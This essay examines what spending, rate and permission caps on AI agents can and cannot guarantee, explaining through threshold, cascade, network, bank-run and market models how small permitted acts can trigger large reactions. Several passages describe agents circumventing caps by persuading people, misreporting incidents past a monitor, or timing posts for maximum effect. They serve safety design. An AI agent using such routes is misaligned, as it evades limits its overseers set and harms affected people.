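# Small actions with large effects in social and economic systems, and what limits on an AI agent's actions can guarantee

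## What an action cap limits and what it leaves open

AI agents are programs, most of them running on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person by operating other software, such as placing orders with a broker, publishing posts or sending email. The companies whose services they use commonly limit what an agent may do, for example how much it may spend on one order or how many messages it may send in a day. These limits don't restrict how other people respond, and the response can be far larger than the act, so a small action can still do great harm. In April 2025, an account on X with about 1,100 followers posted one false headline about US tariffs, and stock markets swung by $2.4 trillion within a ten-minute window around the post, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. Even a limit of one post a day would have allowed it. Nothing suggests that an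 AI agent wrote the headline, but an agent could have.

### The forms a cap takes

An action cap limits the size, number, rate, cost or type of an agent's actions. Suppose a shopkeeper has one agent that writes her posts, trades with her savings and answers her mail. Existing services already offer or impose every common form of cap.

The simplest action cap limits the size of a single action. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets customers set a maximum value for each order their agent places, and its servers reject any order above it. For the shopkeeper's email, the equivalent is a limit on the number of recipients. Google allows a Gmail message from a business account at most 500 recipients outside the sender's organisation.

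A rate cap limits how much an agent does in a given time. X limits accounts without its paid badge to 50 original posts and 200 replies a day. The earlier limit was 2,400 posts, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*. Coinbase customers can set a maximum for all their orders combined over a rolling 24 hours. Google allows 2,000 messages a day but also only 2,000 different outside recipients, so four messages, each sent to a different 500 outside recipients, use up the recipient limit and leave 1,996 messages unused. Which cap an agent reaches first depends on what it is trying to do.

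A total budget limits how much the agent can use up overall. When the retail broker Robinhood opened its service to agents in May 2026, it gave each agent a separate account, and the agent can reach only the money the customer has deposited there (Robinhood, 2026). Coinbase compared such an arrangement in its launch announcement to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account.

Lastly, a cap can be a list of permitted types of action. Robinhood's agents could at first only trade shares. Coinbase gives agents no tool for withdrawing a customer's funds. The shopkeeper might let her agent reply to customers who have written to her but not write to anyone else.

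In *RATION*, a system for controlling what agents may access, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) sort their rules in much the same way, with examples such as "at most $200 per transfer" and "at most 3 emails sent". They care most about whether a rule counts across actions, because checking each action separately can miss the harm caused by repetition. For example, an attacker could plant a line in a log file that induces an agent to keep restarting a service. The agent has permission to restart it, so each restart passes the check, but the repeated restarts keep the service down. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) makes the same point about an agent that grants refunds. A ceiling on each refund sends the large ones to a human approver but lets through any number of refunds just below the ceiling. Coinbase's data payments, a live product, have the same gap. An agent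 can pay at most 5 USDC (a digital token that tracks the dollar) for one request, but the ceiling it can set on each request does not limit its total spending over a session or a day, although other account controls may apply.

Limiting the running total of an agent's actions can close that gap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget with six ceilings, including ceilings on compute cost, the number of irreversible effects and the agent's cumulative "blast radius". The surrounding infrastructure tracks the totals, and when an agent delegates work to another agent, the ceilings can only go down. Even so, a cap may not limit everything a customer expects. Coinbase's spending limits do not apply when an agent closes a position or converts one holding into another, a market order can fill for more than its estimated value, and no limit applies unless the customer sets one.

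### Outcome bounds and reactive systems

An outcome bound limits the harm that results, whatever actions led to it. A guarantee that nobody will lose more than $1,000 because of an agent is an outcome bound, and it is much harder to keep than an action cap under which the agent may spend at most $1,000.

A cap can limit the owner's own losses. If the shopkeeper puts $1,000 into a separate account and her agent can only buy shares outright with it, she can lose at most $1,000 there. This works because the harm in question is her own loss, which is what the cap counts. The gift card comparison is therefore fair, but only for the owner of the card. Existing caps mostly have similarly modest purposes. Coinbase offers isolation so that an unexpected trade costs the customer only what she chose to risk. X explains its limits by the strain on its own systems, and Google wants to "keep systems healthy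 and accounts safe". Their designers never claimed that these limits would prevent a market panic, so it would be unfair to blame the limits for failing to prevent one, and a mistake to assume that they would.

Other people's reactions break the link between the cap and the bound. A system is reactive if its members observe an action and change their own behaviour because of it. A private spreadsheet is not reactive. If an agent alters one cell, the only other changes are those the formulas compute. A stock market is reactive because traders watch prices and orders and trade on what they see. A bank is also reactive, since depositors may leave when they hear that others are leaving, and so is a group chat. The same agent can work in both kinds of system under the same cap.

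An agent can also get around its own cap through the reactions of others. An early statement of this appears in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. Their example is an agent that may send email but may not take some other action, so it emails a person and persuades them to take that action. The paper suggests that deployers should confine the agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels, which helps if the monitor can recognise when an email is meant to get someone to act for the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) extends the point to systems that have no power to act, since people and other software can turn a model's outputs into actions.

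No bad intention on anyone's part is necessary, and the agent need not step outside its permissions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested agents that worked alongside other agents, with a monitor that blocked every action outside the task an agent had received. The monitor stopped the harm that travelled through such actions. It could do nothing about an agent that misreported how severe its own incident was, because reporting was part of its job, and the misreport still occasionally set another agent back. The paper's conclusion is that "Scope enforcement and harm prevention are different guarantees." The settings were artificial and the harm was small, so the experiment gives no measure of how much harm gets through in practice. It does establish that some does, with the monitor working perfectly. (On the formal side, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026)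 proves that two agents can each be safe alone and unsafe together.)

The "blast radius" ceiling in *Bounded Agents*, which seems to cap effects directly, can be no better than the forecasts it relies on. The infrastructure checks the budget before each action goes ahead, when nobody has yet reacted, so it has to count predicted effects against the budget. The effects of deleting a file are easy to predict, but predicting those of a public post means predicting what thousands of strangers will do.

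### Gain, and why it needs units and a window

Gain is the size of the total response divided by the size of the action that preceded it, with both in stated units. It gives a compact way to see what a cap controls. Suppose that an agent may take at most *n* actions, each of size at most *c*, and that no action in this system has a gain above *G*. Then

total response ≤ *n* × *c* × *G*.

The cap fixes *n* and *c*, but *G* depends on the system in which the agent acts. Suppose the agent may place ten orders a day of at most $200 each, for a total of $2,000. If other people move one dollar for each dollar the agent trades, the response is $2,000. If they move $5,000 for each dollar, the response is $10 million, even though the agent has obeyed its cap. A tighter cap reduces the total in proportion, which is useful, but nobody can calculate the harm without knowing *G*. The formula also assumes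 that responses to separate actions add up, which can be false when one action changes how people respond to the next.

The units matter because many acts have no natural size. The tariff post cost nothing to publish. Its gain can be expressed as $2.4 trillion per post or, if we count the account's followers, as roughly $2.2 billion per follower. Neither figure would help predict the effect of the next post. Gains are comparable only when they use the same units, such as dollars of market value per dollar traded, or further shares per share.

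The time window matters at least as much. The $2.4 trillion figure covers 10:08 to 10:18 a.m., and the post appeared at about 10:11, so the window includes about three minutes before the act to which people attribute the swing. Dividing one quantity by another does not show that one caused the other, which is why gain is defined here in terms of an action that *preceded* a response. A window that closed later, after the White House had denied the story, might show a far smaller net change, because a price that rises on a false report tends to fall back after the correction.

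Compare a loss that does not come back. On 22 February 2026 an AI trading bot by the name of Lobstar Wilde meant to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and sent everything it held, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account, as Finder's *What happens to your money* relates. That is roughly a ten-millionth of the tariff swing. Yet the money had left the bot's hands, while most people who owned shares through those ten minutes in April and did not trade were left about where the rumour had found them. Some did trade, of course. Anyone who bought on the false headline and sold on the denial lost real money, although mostly to whoever was on the other side of the trade. Adding up swings in market value counts none of this correctly. (The bot also shows a weakness in budgets. Its builder had given it $50,000, so a budget defined as "whatever is in the account" had grown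 about fivefold by the time it failed.)

Law and insurance already distinguish a fall in value from a loss of property. Under the California Labor Code's *§ 1107.2* (2025), protections for whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks from AI models do not count a fall in the value of equity as damage to or loss of property. According to Finder, the body that protects American brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not a decline in an investment's value. A fall in prices can still lead to lasting losses if it forces a fund to sell or frightens a bank's depositors. But price swings and lasting losses are separate quantities, so anyone stating an outcome bound has to specify which one it limits.

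### Trigger and underlying condition

A large reaction needs a trigger, which is the event that starts it, and an underlying condition, which is the fragility that makes it large. On the Sunday in February 2026 when Lobstar Wilde gave away its money, a small firm, Citrini Research, published an essay written as a fictional memo from June 2028, in which AI had pushed American unemployment above 10 per cent. The next day the Dow Jones index fell 1.7 per cent. The essay contributed to the sell-off, which PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* put at an estimated $300 billion.

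The essay was probably not the only cause of the $300 billion loss. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* lists other possible causes. The AI company Anthropic had released a tool that same Monday for COBOL, an old programming language on which banks still rely, and IBM's shares fell 13.2 per cent. US tariff policy was shifting again, and American shares were very expensive by historical standards. James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, said that his essay was a "focus point" for investors who already had these worries. The same essay might have had no effect on share prices in a calmer month.

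An action cap can only remove triggers. If the underlying condition is bad enough, another event may set off the same fall a week later, in which case the cap will only have delayed it. The delay can still help, because conditions sometimes improve in a week. But a cap that would have prevented the trigger would not necessarily have prevented the whole reaction.

### Possible, common, or brought about on purpose

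Discussions of small acts and large effects tend to treat three claims as one: that large reactions to small acts are possible, that they are common, and that someone can cause them on purpose. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences for caps.

One good case, or a model that explains how such a case could arise, is enough to show that a small action can cause a large reaction. If this is true, even a tight cap on the size of actions cannot alone guarantee an outcome if it still permits such an action.

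We can learn almost nothing about how often a post or an order has a large effect from a collection of striking cases, however long. Newspapers reported the Citrini essay because markets fell, and they did not report the other essays published that Sunday. To estimate the frequency, we would need to count all the posts, including those that nobody read. That frequency matters a great deal for caps on the number and rate of actions, because if large effects are rare, a rate cap is effective for one agent but much less so for many. Suppose, for illustration, that one post in a million sets off a large reaction and that nobody can tell beforehand which one. An agent limited to 50 posts a day would take about 55 years, on average, to set off its first large reaction. A thousand agents, each under the same limit, would together take an average of 20 days.

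The hardest claim to establish is that someone could cause such a reaction on purpose. A person who sets one off by accident shows only that it can happen. Van Geelen, for example, told Bloomberg that he would not have made the essay free if he had thought that stocks would move. To show control, someone would have to name the effect in advance, act, and get it more often than chance allows. Even partial control could greatly shorten the wait. In the example above, an agent whose judgement raised its odds from one in a million to one in a thousand would wait only 20 days, the same as a thousand unskilled agents. An agent that could reliably pick its moment would need only one post, which every cap permits.

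Mathematical models, formal guarantees and reports of single cases are mainly evidence of what is possible. Experiments on people and large data sets on sharing, deposits and prices help estimate how often small actions have large effects and how large the gain usually is. The evidence on deliberate effects is thinner, and comes from simulated populations of agents and studies of how well people and machines forecast. Markets, banks and messaging apps have operated under their own limits for years, and their experience is the closest there is to a direct test of what a cap achieves.

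## Models of how behaviour spreads from person to person

An action cap does not limit the gain *G*, because *G* depends on how other people respond. Since the 1970s, sociologists and economists have built simple models of such responses. People in these models usually have two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, and each person's choice depends on what others have already done. The same act can therefore spread to nobody in one group and to everybody in another, and the models are simple enough that we can trace why.

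### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Someone with a lot to lose from an arrest has a high threshold, and someone who would riot alone has a threshold of 0. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

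If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but the riot would end there because everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. The broken window that brought in 99 further rioters in the first crowd would bring in none in the second, although the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. No opinion poll could distinguish the two crowds. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

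The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people rioting at time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the riot stops growing at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*. For everyone in a group of *N* to join, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or less, at every level *L* from 0 to *N* − 1. One gap near the bottom is enough to stop it.

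Small changes can also have large effects when thresholds follow a bell curve instead of a neat row. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. As he raised the standard deviation towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, but just above that value it jumped to nearly 100. The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. If a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent and crowds of 100 form at random, 37 per cent of the crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So about half of all crowds produce no rioters or only one, although everyone in another crowd from the same city might riot.

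Real people don't follow a threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the simulation with a bell curve of thresholds at its critical point, but let people join too early or drop out by mistake, at an average rate of 3 per cent. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the groups of 100 rioted almost in full and the rest stalled. Once people made mistakes, these groups converged on full participation within 25 rounds, because somebody joined early and filled the gap in thresholds, though groups of ten stayed unpredictable. Mistakes sometimes started riots in groups that had too few people willing to go first.

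If a large crowd is that close to rioting, someone else will probably commit the missing first act, so an action cap that stops an AI agent from committing it would do little more than delay the riot. But some complications make a large riot less likely. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 most often ended with one rioter, and the altered crowd rarely got beyond five or ten.

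### Chains of copies

A different model ignores the size of the crowd and follows a chain. One person shares a post, some of those who see it share it in turn, and so on. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of further acts that one act directly causes. One original act leads to *R* acts on average in the next step, *R*² in the step after that, and so on. When *R* is below 1, the steps shrink and the total, including the original act, is

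1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

An *R* of 0.5 gives 2 acts on average, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100. The difference between 0.9 and 0.99 would be hard to detect in a small sample of shares, yet it makes the average chain ten times as large.

Few chains are near the average size. Suppose that *R* is 0.9 and that the number of further acts each act causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Then 41 per cent of original acts cause nothing further, and about four chains in five end before they reach the average of 10 acts. Roughly one in 60 grows to 100 acts or more, and these chains contain about a third of all the acts. If the shopkeeper's agent from the earlier example wrote 50 posts under these conditions, there would be a chance of about 40 per cent that none of them started a chain of 100 acts or more. She might then reasonably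 but wrongly conclude that her agent's posts don't spread.

At *R* = 1 the sum has no finite value. Every chain still ends eventually, but a chain 100 times as large is only about ten times as rare. Above 1, some chains keep growing until they run short of people who have not yet acted. With *R* at 1.1, about 82 per cent of chains still die out on their own, while each of the others reaches nearly a fifth of a large population, if people mix at random. An observer who sees most posts disappear therefore can't tell from that alone whether *R* is above or below 1.

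A limit on the number of posts an agent makes reduces the number of chains but does not change *R*, which depends on the audience and the post's content.

### Information cascades

Neither model explains why a sensible person would copy others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people may copy earlier choices and disregard their own information, even when it points the other way. This is called an information cascade. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model in the same year and called it herd behaviour.

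Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new product, which is as likely to be good as bad. Each person has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each also sees what earlier people chose, but not their hints. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first person has only his own hint and follows it, so everyone later can work out what it was. The second person makes the same choice if her hint agrees with his. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel and she tosses a coin. When the first two have made the same choice, the third person should copy them whatever his own hint. Even if his hint cancels the first person's, the second person's choice still favours copying, since she more likely than not had a hint to match. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from his choice, so she should copy too, as should everyone after her. If the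 first two made different choices, their hints cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two choices. Suppose the product is good. Both people reject it if both hints are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or if the first hint is wrong, the second is right and the coin goes against it (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105). Together that is 0.195. By the same reasoning both adopt it with probability 0.595. In the remaining 0.21 of cases the process restarts with the same odds, so the eventual chance of a wrong cascade is

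0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.247,

or about 25 per cent. A million people who decide in this way are right 75 per cent of the time, hardly better than one person alone at 70 per cent. If they could see one another's hints, they would almost certainly get it right. And the decision comes early: the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 1 in 2,500. One or two early choices, perhaps settled by a coin, decide for everyone.

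Such cascades also break easily, because they rest on two people's choices, however many have joined since, and everyone in them knows this. Those two choices put the odds at about 3 to 1 in favour of the product. A contrary hint lowers them to about 1.3 to 1, so a person who has one still adopts. If a public announcement then comes out against the product, anyone whose own hint is also unfavourable will reject it, even if such announcements are right only 57 per cent of the time and so are much weaker evidence than a private hint. That rejection gives later people new information. The cascade is then broken but not necessarily reversed, since people go back to using their own information and may well end up in the old cascade again.

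Small differences between people can matter as much as small announcements. If everyone knows that the first person has slightly better information than the rest, the second person copies him and everyone after that does the same, so all their choices depend on one person's imperfect information. An AI agent with a modest reputation for accuracy could set off this kind of copying with one permitted post.

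The assumptions are strict, however. People choose once, in a known order, and they see others' choices but not their reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that cascades generally don't form when people can choose from a continuous range, such as how much to buy, because small differences in what people know then show up in what they do. Banerjee's model is an exception because, although the range is continuous, only the exactly right choice earns the reward, so people do better by copying a predecessor's choice exactly.

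### Networks, and why cascades can be rare and huge

Granovetter's rioters can all see one another, and each member of an information cascade sees everyone who went before. Most people, however, watch only a few others. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) connects each person at random to a limited number of neighbours, and each person switches once a set fraction of those neighbours have switched.

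If people switch once at least 18 per cent of their neighbours have, a person with five neighbours needs only one of them to switch first, because one in five is 20 per cent, while a person with six neighbours needs two. Watts calls people whom a single neighbour can switch "vulnerable". One initial act can spread through a large network only if the vulnerable people are linked to one another in a group that extends throughout the network. Once that group has switched, the people who needed two or three examples have them, and nearly everyone connected to the network follows.

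At this threshold, a single act can set off what Watts calls a global cascade only if people have between one and about six neighbours on average. Below that range, the network is too fragmented for behaviour to spread far. If the average is higher, most people have too many neighbours for one of them to make a difference.

At the sparse edge of the window, cascades come in all sizes, with the same mathematical pattern as the branching model at *R* = 1. Near the dense edge, almost every cascade is tiny, but very rarely one takes over the entire network. Watts saw this happen once in a set of 1,000 trials near that edge, and nothing about the starting act distinguished it from the other 999. At that rate, someone who watched 500 trials would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no such cascade. In a system like that, a long record without a large cascade under a cap is weak evidence that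 the next permitted act is safe.

More connections therefore make a global cascade less likely near the dense edge but larger if it comes. Variety has mixed effects too. When people's thresholds differ more, cascades are possible in a wider range of networks, while large differences in the number of neighbours tend to make the network safer against a random first act. (Well-connected people are much more likely than average to start a global cascade at the sparse edge and have little such advantage at the dense one, which matters for an agent that can choose whom to influence.)

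### Behaviour that needs several exposures

A person can pass on a piece of news after hearing it from one acquaintance, but most people want to see several others they know join a dangerous protest before they join it themselves. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, called the spread of such behaviour complex contagion. Their other examples include avant-garde fashions and unproven technologies.

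The distinction changes which connections matter. A long tie, meaning a link between two people whose social circles are otherwise separate, carries news quickly into a new group. But if everyone needs two examples before acting, one enthusiast cannot spread a behaviour to a friend in a distant city, because the friend has only one example. The behaviour needs a wide bridge, meaning several ties between the same two groups. Such bridges are common among neighbours, and *Complex contagions* (2022) adds that they also form over long distances among peers on sites such as Facebook.

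A single message therefore often fails to spread a costly or risky behaviour, and repeating it may not help, since ten messages from one account still come from one source. A cap on one agent's messages looks fairly strong here, but weaker if many agents, each within its own cap, contact the same people, because together they provide several sources.

People don't always need several exposures before they adopt a behaviour. According to *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), long ties speed up the spread if people sometimes act on fewer examples than their threshold requires. The lone friend in the distant city sometimes joins anyway and becomes an example to others there. Macy and Evtushenko found a similar effect in their crowds, where a little randomness let the riot spread despite a gap in people's thresholds. So one message will usually fail, but its failure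 isn't guaranteed.

### Hidden thresholds and surprising revolutions

We know the thresholds in all of these examples because we made them up. The economist Timur Kuran, in work published from 1989 onwards, asked what happens when nobody knows them. Under a repressive government, many people praise in public what they dislike in private, which he called preference falsification. Each of them would join an open opposition if it grew large enough to make joining safe, but the size each person requires depends on private feelings that neither the police nor the opposition can observe.

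The 100 people in the square could also be potential protesters. If nobody has a threshold of 1, one dissident protests alone, perhaps for years. If one person at threshold 2 then becomes slightly angrier and moves to threshold 1, all 100 come out. Nothing visible changes beforehand, so the government and its opponents are equally surprised. Afterwards people reveal their old grievances, and the revolution looks inevitable. Kuran's account has been used to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union took people by surprise.

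People in an information cascade copy others on thin evidence and will reconsider when a little more arrives. People who conform out of fear have no such reason to change, and each additional conformist makes defiance more dangerous. According to the 2021 survey of information cascades, fear-based conformity in Kuran's model resists most small shocks and gives way only if people's hidden thresholds happen to be close to a tipping point. A weak public message can therefore disrupt conformity in one population but have no effect in another that looks equally obedient.

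Hidden thresholds also make the theory too easy to apply in hindsight. Slee (2012) noted in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that cascade models became one of the leading explanations of the Arab Spring. But if nobody measured the thresholds in advance, some set of thresholds will fit almost any outcome. For example, we can explain a large revolt by assuming there were no gaps between thresholds, or a small one by assuming there was a gap. Without prior measurements, we can't use the theory to predict what the next protest will do.

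### From possibility to frequency

If an AI agent capped at one act breaks the first window, it stays within its cap, but all 100 people may still riot. Ruling this out requires showing that the conditions for such spread are absent. In these models, that could mean finding, for example, a gap among the low thresholds or an *R* well below 1.

It is difficult to measure how often real groups meet those conditions. Granovetter conceded that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. The best test he could report came from David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Using data from 18 villages, Dozier estimated how thresholds depended on the women's circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted worse than ordinary statistical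 methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost exact. However, some of the circumstances could not have been known before the women made their choices, so this was not a true forecast.

Watts faced a similar difficulty in 2002, when he did not have the data to say which of his two patterns of cascade sizes describes which real systems. One pattern has cascades of every size, and the other has many tiny cascades and a rare enormous one. Both fit the general observation that large cascades are rare, but they have different consequences for anyone setting a cap. In the first pattern, medium-sized cascades give some warning of larger ones, while the second gives almost none.

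## Models of bank runs and market feedback

In Granovetter's model, people join a riot once they see enough others rioting. Bank depositors can't safely wait to see what others do, because the money may be gone by the time they see a queue. They have to act on what they expect other depositors to do, and those expectations can change all at once, without anyone having acted first. Traders face a similar problem when they try to work out why a price has moved and who will have to sell next.

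### A run on a sound bank

Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) showed that a bank with good investments can fail merely because its depositors expect it to. Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) worked through the argument with numbers.

A hundred people each have $1 to save. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. Each $1 invested grows to $2 by the end but returns only $1 if cashed in early. A person who invests alone therefore gets $1 or $2, depending on luck. A bank can narrow that gap. It collects the $100, invests it and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only 25 people do, the bank cashes in $32 of its investments, the other $68 doubles to $136, and the remaining 75 depositors get about $1.81 each. The average payment is slightly lower than for people who invest alone ($1.68 against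 $1.75), but people who dislike risk enough prefer the bank.

The bank can't check who really needs money early, so it has to pay anyone who asks. If a share *f* of the depositors withdraw early, each of those who wait gets

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*)

until the money runs out.

| Share who withdraw early | Payment for leaving early | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.28 | $1.81 |
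| 40% | $1.28 | $1.63 |
| 56.25% | $1.28 | $1.28 |
| 70% | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 79% or more | $1.28, until the bank has nothing left | $0 |

A patient depositor, meaning one who doesn't need the money early, should withdraw if she expects more than 56.25 per cent of depositors to do so, and otherwise keep her money in the bank. Two expectations are therefore self-fulfilling. If everyone expects only the 25 people who need their money to withdraw, only those 25 do, and if everyone expects a run, everyone withdraws. In a run the bank has $100 to meet claims of $128, so it can pay 78 people in full and almost nothing to the rest. Together the depositors get $100 instead of $168. The run itself causes this $68 loss, which was not hidden in the bank's accounts beforehand.

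If an AI agent withdraws $1 that its owner doesn't need yet, the number of early withdrawals rises from 25 to 26 and each person who waits loses about one cent. A message from the same agent could do far more harm, because it could change what depositors expect of one another. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that the bank is performing poorly. Even readers who know the story is wrong may withdraw, because they think others will act on it. He adds that sunspots could cause a run if everyone believed that they did. Economists now use "sunspot" for any signal that affects behaviour but has no bearing on the bank's health.

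However, such a signal has to be public. To start a run, it must make people expect more than 56 withdrawals instead of 25. A depositor who hears a rumour in private has little reason to think that more than 30 other patient depositors have heard it too. So a cap on how many people an agent may write to privately offers some protection against a run, but a cap of one public post a day offers very little.

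The model also applies outside ordinary banking. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* uses it to explain the 2007 collapse of the market for asset-backed commercial paper, where investment vehicles bought long-lived assets, such as mortgage-backed securities, with money borrowed for much shorter periods. A panic could be collectively irrational even though each lender had good reason to want to be among the first to withdraw their money.

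Not every historical run fits this account. An essay from the Cato Institute argues that the theory is based more on myths about American banking than on its history. It endorses Wigmore's view that depositors in 1933 considered their banks perfectly sound but withdrew their money to get gold, because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar. If so, they would have had reason to withdraw even if nobody else did.

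### One threshold instead of two outcomes

Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't determine which of the two outcomes will occur. Goldstein and Pauzner point out in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that it therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a run is. This makes runs look arbitrary, as if a stray rumour were as dangerous to a strong bank as to a weak one.

*Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) traces the problem to the older model's unrealistic assumption that everyone knows exactly how good the bank's investments are, and knows that everyone else knows. Morris and Shin instead give each depositor a slightly inaccurate private estimate of their quality. Economists call models of this kind global games.

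In a simplified version, *r* measures the quality of the bank's investments, and *w* is the share of patient depositors who withdraw. A patient depositor gains *r* − *w* if she stays and 0 if she leaves. If *r* is below 0, she should leave whatever the others do, and if it is above 1, she should stay. Between 0 and 1, her best choice depends on how many others withdraw. If everyone knows *r* exactly, a run and no run are both possible anywhere in this range.

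Small private errors remove one of them. A depositor whose estimate is below 0 leaves. One whose estimate is just above 0 expects about half of the others to have lower estimates and leave. She therefore expects to lose about 0.5 by staying, so she leaves too. Depositors with slightly higher estimates can work this out and also leave, and the same reasoning then applies to those with estimates slightly above theirs. Similar reasoning works downwards from 1, since depositors with estimates above 1 stay, which leads those just below 1 to stay too. The two lines of reasoning meet at 0.5, where a depositor expects half of the others to leave and is indifferent between leaving and staying. Depositors therefore leave if their estimates are below 0.5 and stay if they are above it.

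Real depositors are unlikely to reason through all these steps, but Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that a depositor makes the same choice if she treats every possible share of withdrawals as equally likely and picks the better option. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* reports that laboratory experiments support the theory's prediction.

The effect of bad news then depends on how close the bank is to the threshold. Suppose the errors in depositors' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02. If *r* falls from 0.71 to 0.69, practically no patient depositors leave before or after the fall. If it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the share who leave rises from 31 to 69 per cent. An agent's message that lowered everyone's estimate by 0.02 would do practically no harm in the first case but would more than double the number of patient depositors who leave in the second. The second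 case is a high-leverage moment, a time when the same permitted action has a much larger gain than usual.

So runs in this model happen to weak banks rather than arbitrarily, but they are still panics. If *r* is 0.3, everyone would gain by staying, yet almost everyone leaves because they expect the others to. Goldstein and Pauzner find the same in a model closer to Diamond and Dybvig's. Their threshold rises with the payment the bank promises to people who withdraw early, so a bank that offers more protection against bad luck is more prone to runs.

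It is hard to tell from the historical evidence whether panic or weak banks caused runs. Gorton (1988) studied American bank panics between 1863 and 1914 and concluded that they occurred when the perceived riskiness of deposits crossed a threshold. Morris and Shin point out that their model predicts the same pattern, so his finding doesn't rule out self-fulfilling panics. As a sharper test, they suggest checking whether the information depositors could see most easily had the largest effect on withdrawals, even after allowing for the true state of the banks.

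The model can also imply modest amplification. In a related example, lenders decide whether to keep funding a project. When the project's prospects worsen, the threshold below which it collapses also rises. Close to the threshold, the risk of collapse rises about 1.66 times as fast as it would if the threshold stayed fixed.

### When everyone sees the same signal

Depositors learn something about the bank from a public announcement, and they also learn what other depositors have heard. Morris and Shin call the extra influence an announcement has because of this shared knowledge the publicity multiplier. They measure it by asking how much more favorable a depositor's private information must be to offset a less favorable public signal, and comparing that with the amount needed if only the information about the bank mattered.

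Suppose the public signal and the private estimates each have a standard error of 0.5 on the scale for *r*. By Morris and Shin's formula, the multiplier can then reach about 4.7. At that value, if the public signal worsens by 0.1, a wavering depositor's private estimate has to improve by 0.47 for her to stay, even though the two signals are equally informative about the bank. The public signal can matter even when people almost ignore it in judging the bank. In one of their examples, an unfavorable public signal of one third raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.7, because each person expects the others to be a little more pessimistic than she is.

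If public information becomes accurate enough relative to private information, the single threshold disappears and both outcomes become possible again. In the example with equal errors, this can happen once the errors fall below about 0.33. This qualification is important because public information comes not only from outside sources, such as a regulator's announcements, but also from markets themselves. *Crises and Prices*, by Angeletos and Werning, adds a financial market whose price combines everyone's private information and makes it public. More accurate private information then makes the price more accurate too, and when the noise is small enough, multiple outcomes return, sometimes including more than one possible price. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* acknowledges that the conditions for a single outcome fail in such settings when private signals are sufficiently accurate.

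The answer to the charge of arbitrariness is therefore convincing for a bank whose depositors rely mostly on scattered private impressions, but weaker for one whose share price they all watch. A false post that moves that price could act as a sunspot.

### How an order moves a price

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, gave the standard explanation of why an order moves a price at all. One trader knows what a share is really worth, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. A dealer sees only the combined order. Net buying might mean that the informed trader has good news, so the dealer raises the price in proportion:

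price change = *λ* × net order, with *λ* = *σ*ᵥ / (2*σ*ᵤ).

Here *σ*ᵥ is the dealer's uncertainty about the share's value and *σ*ᵤ is the usual size of the uninformed trading, both as standard deviations. If *σ*ᵥ is $2 and *σ*ᵤ is 10,000 shares, *λ* is $0.0001 per share, so an order for 100 shares raises the price by one cent. If the company has 10 million shares at $50 each, the order costs $5,000 and adds $100,000 to the company's market value, or $20 for each dollar traded. Nobody has lost $100,000, though, and the increase should disappear once people learn that the order carried no news.

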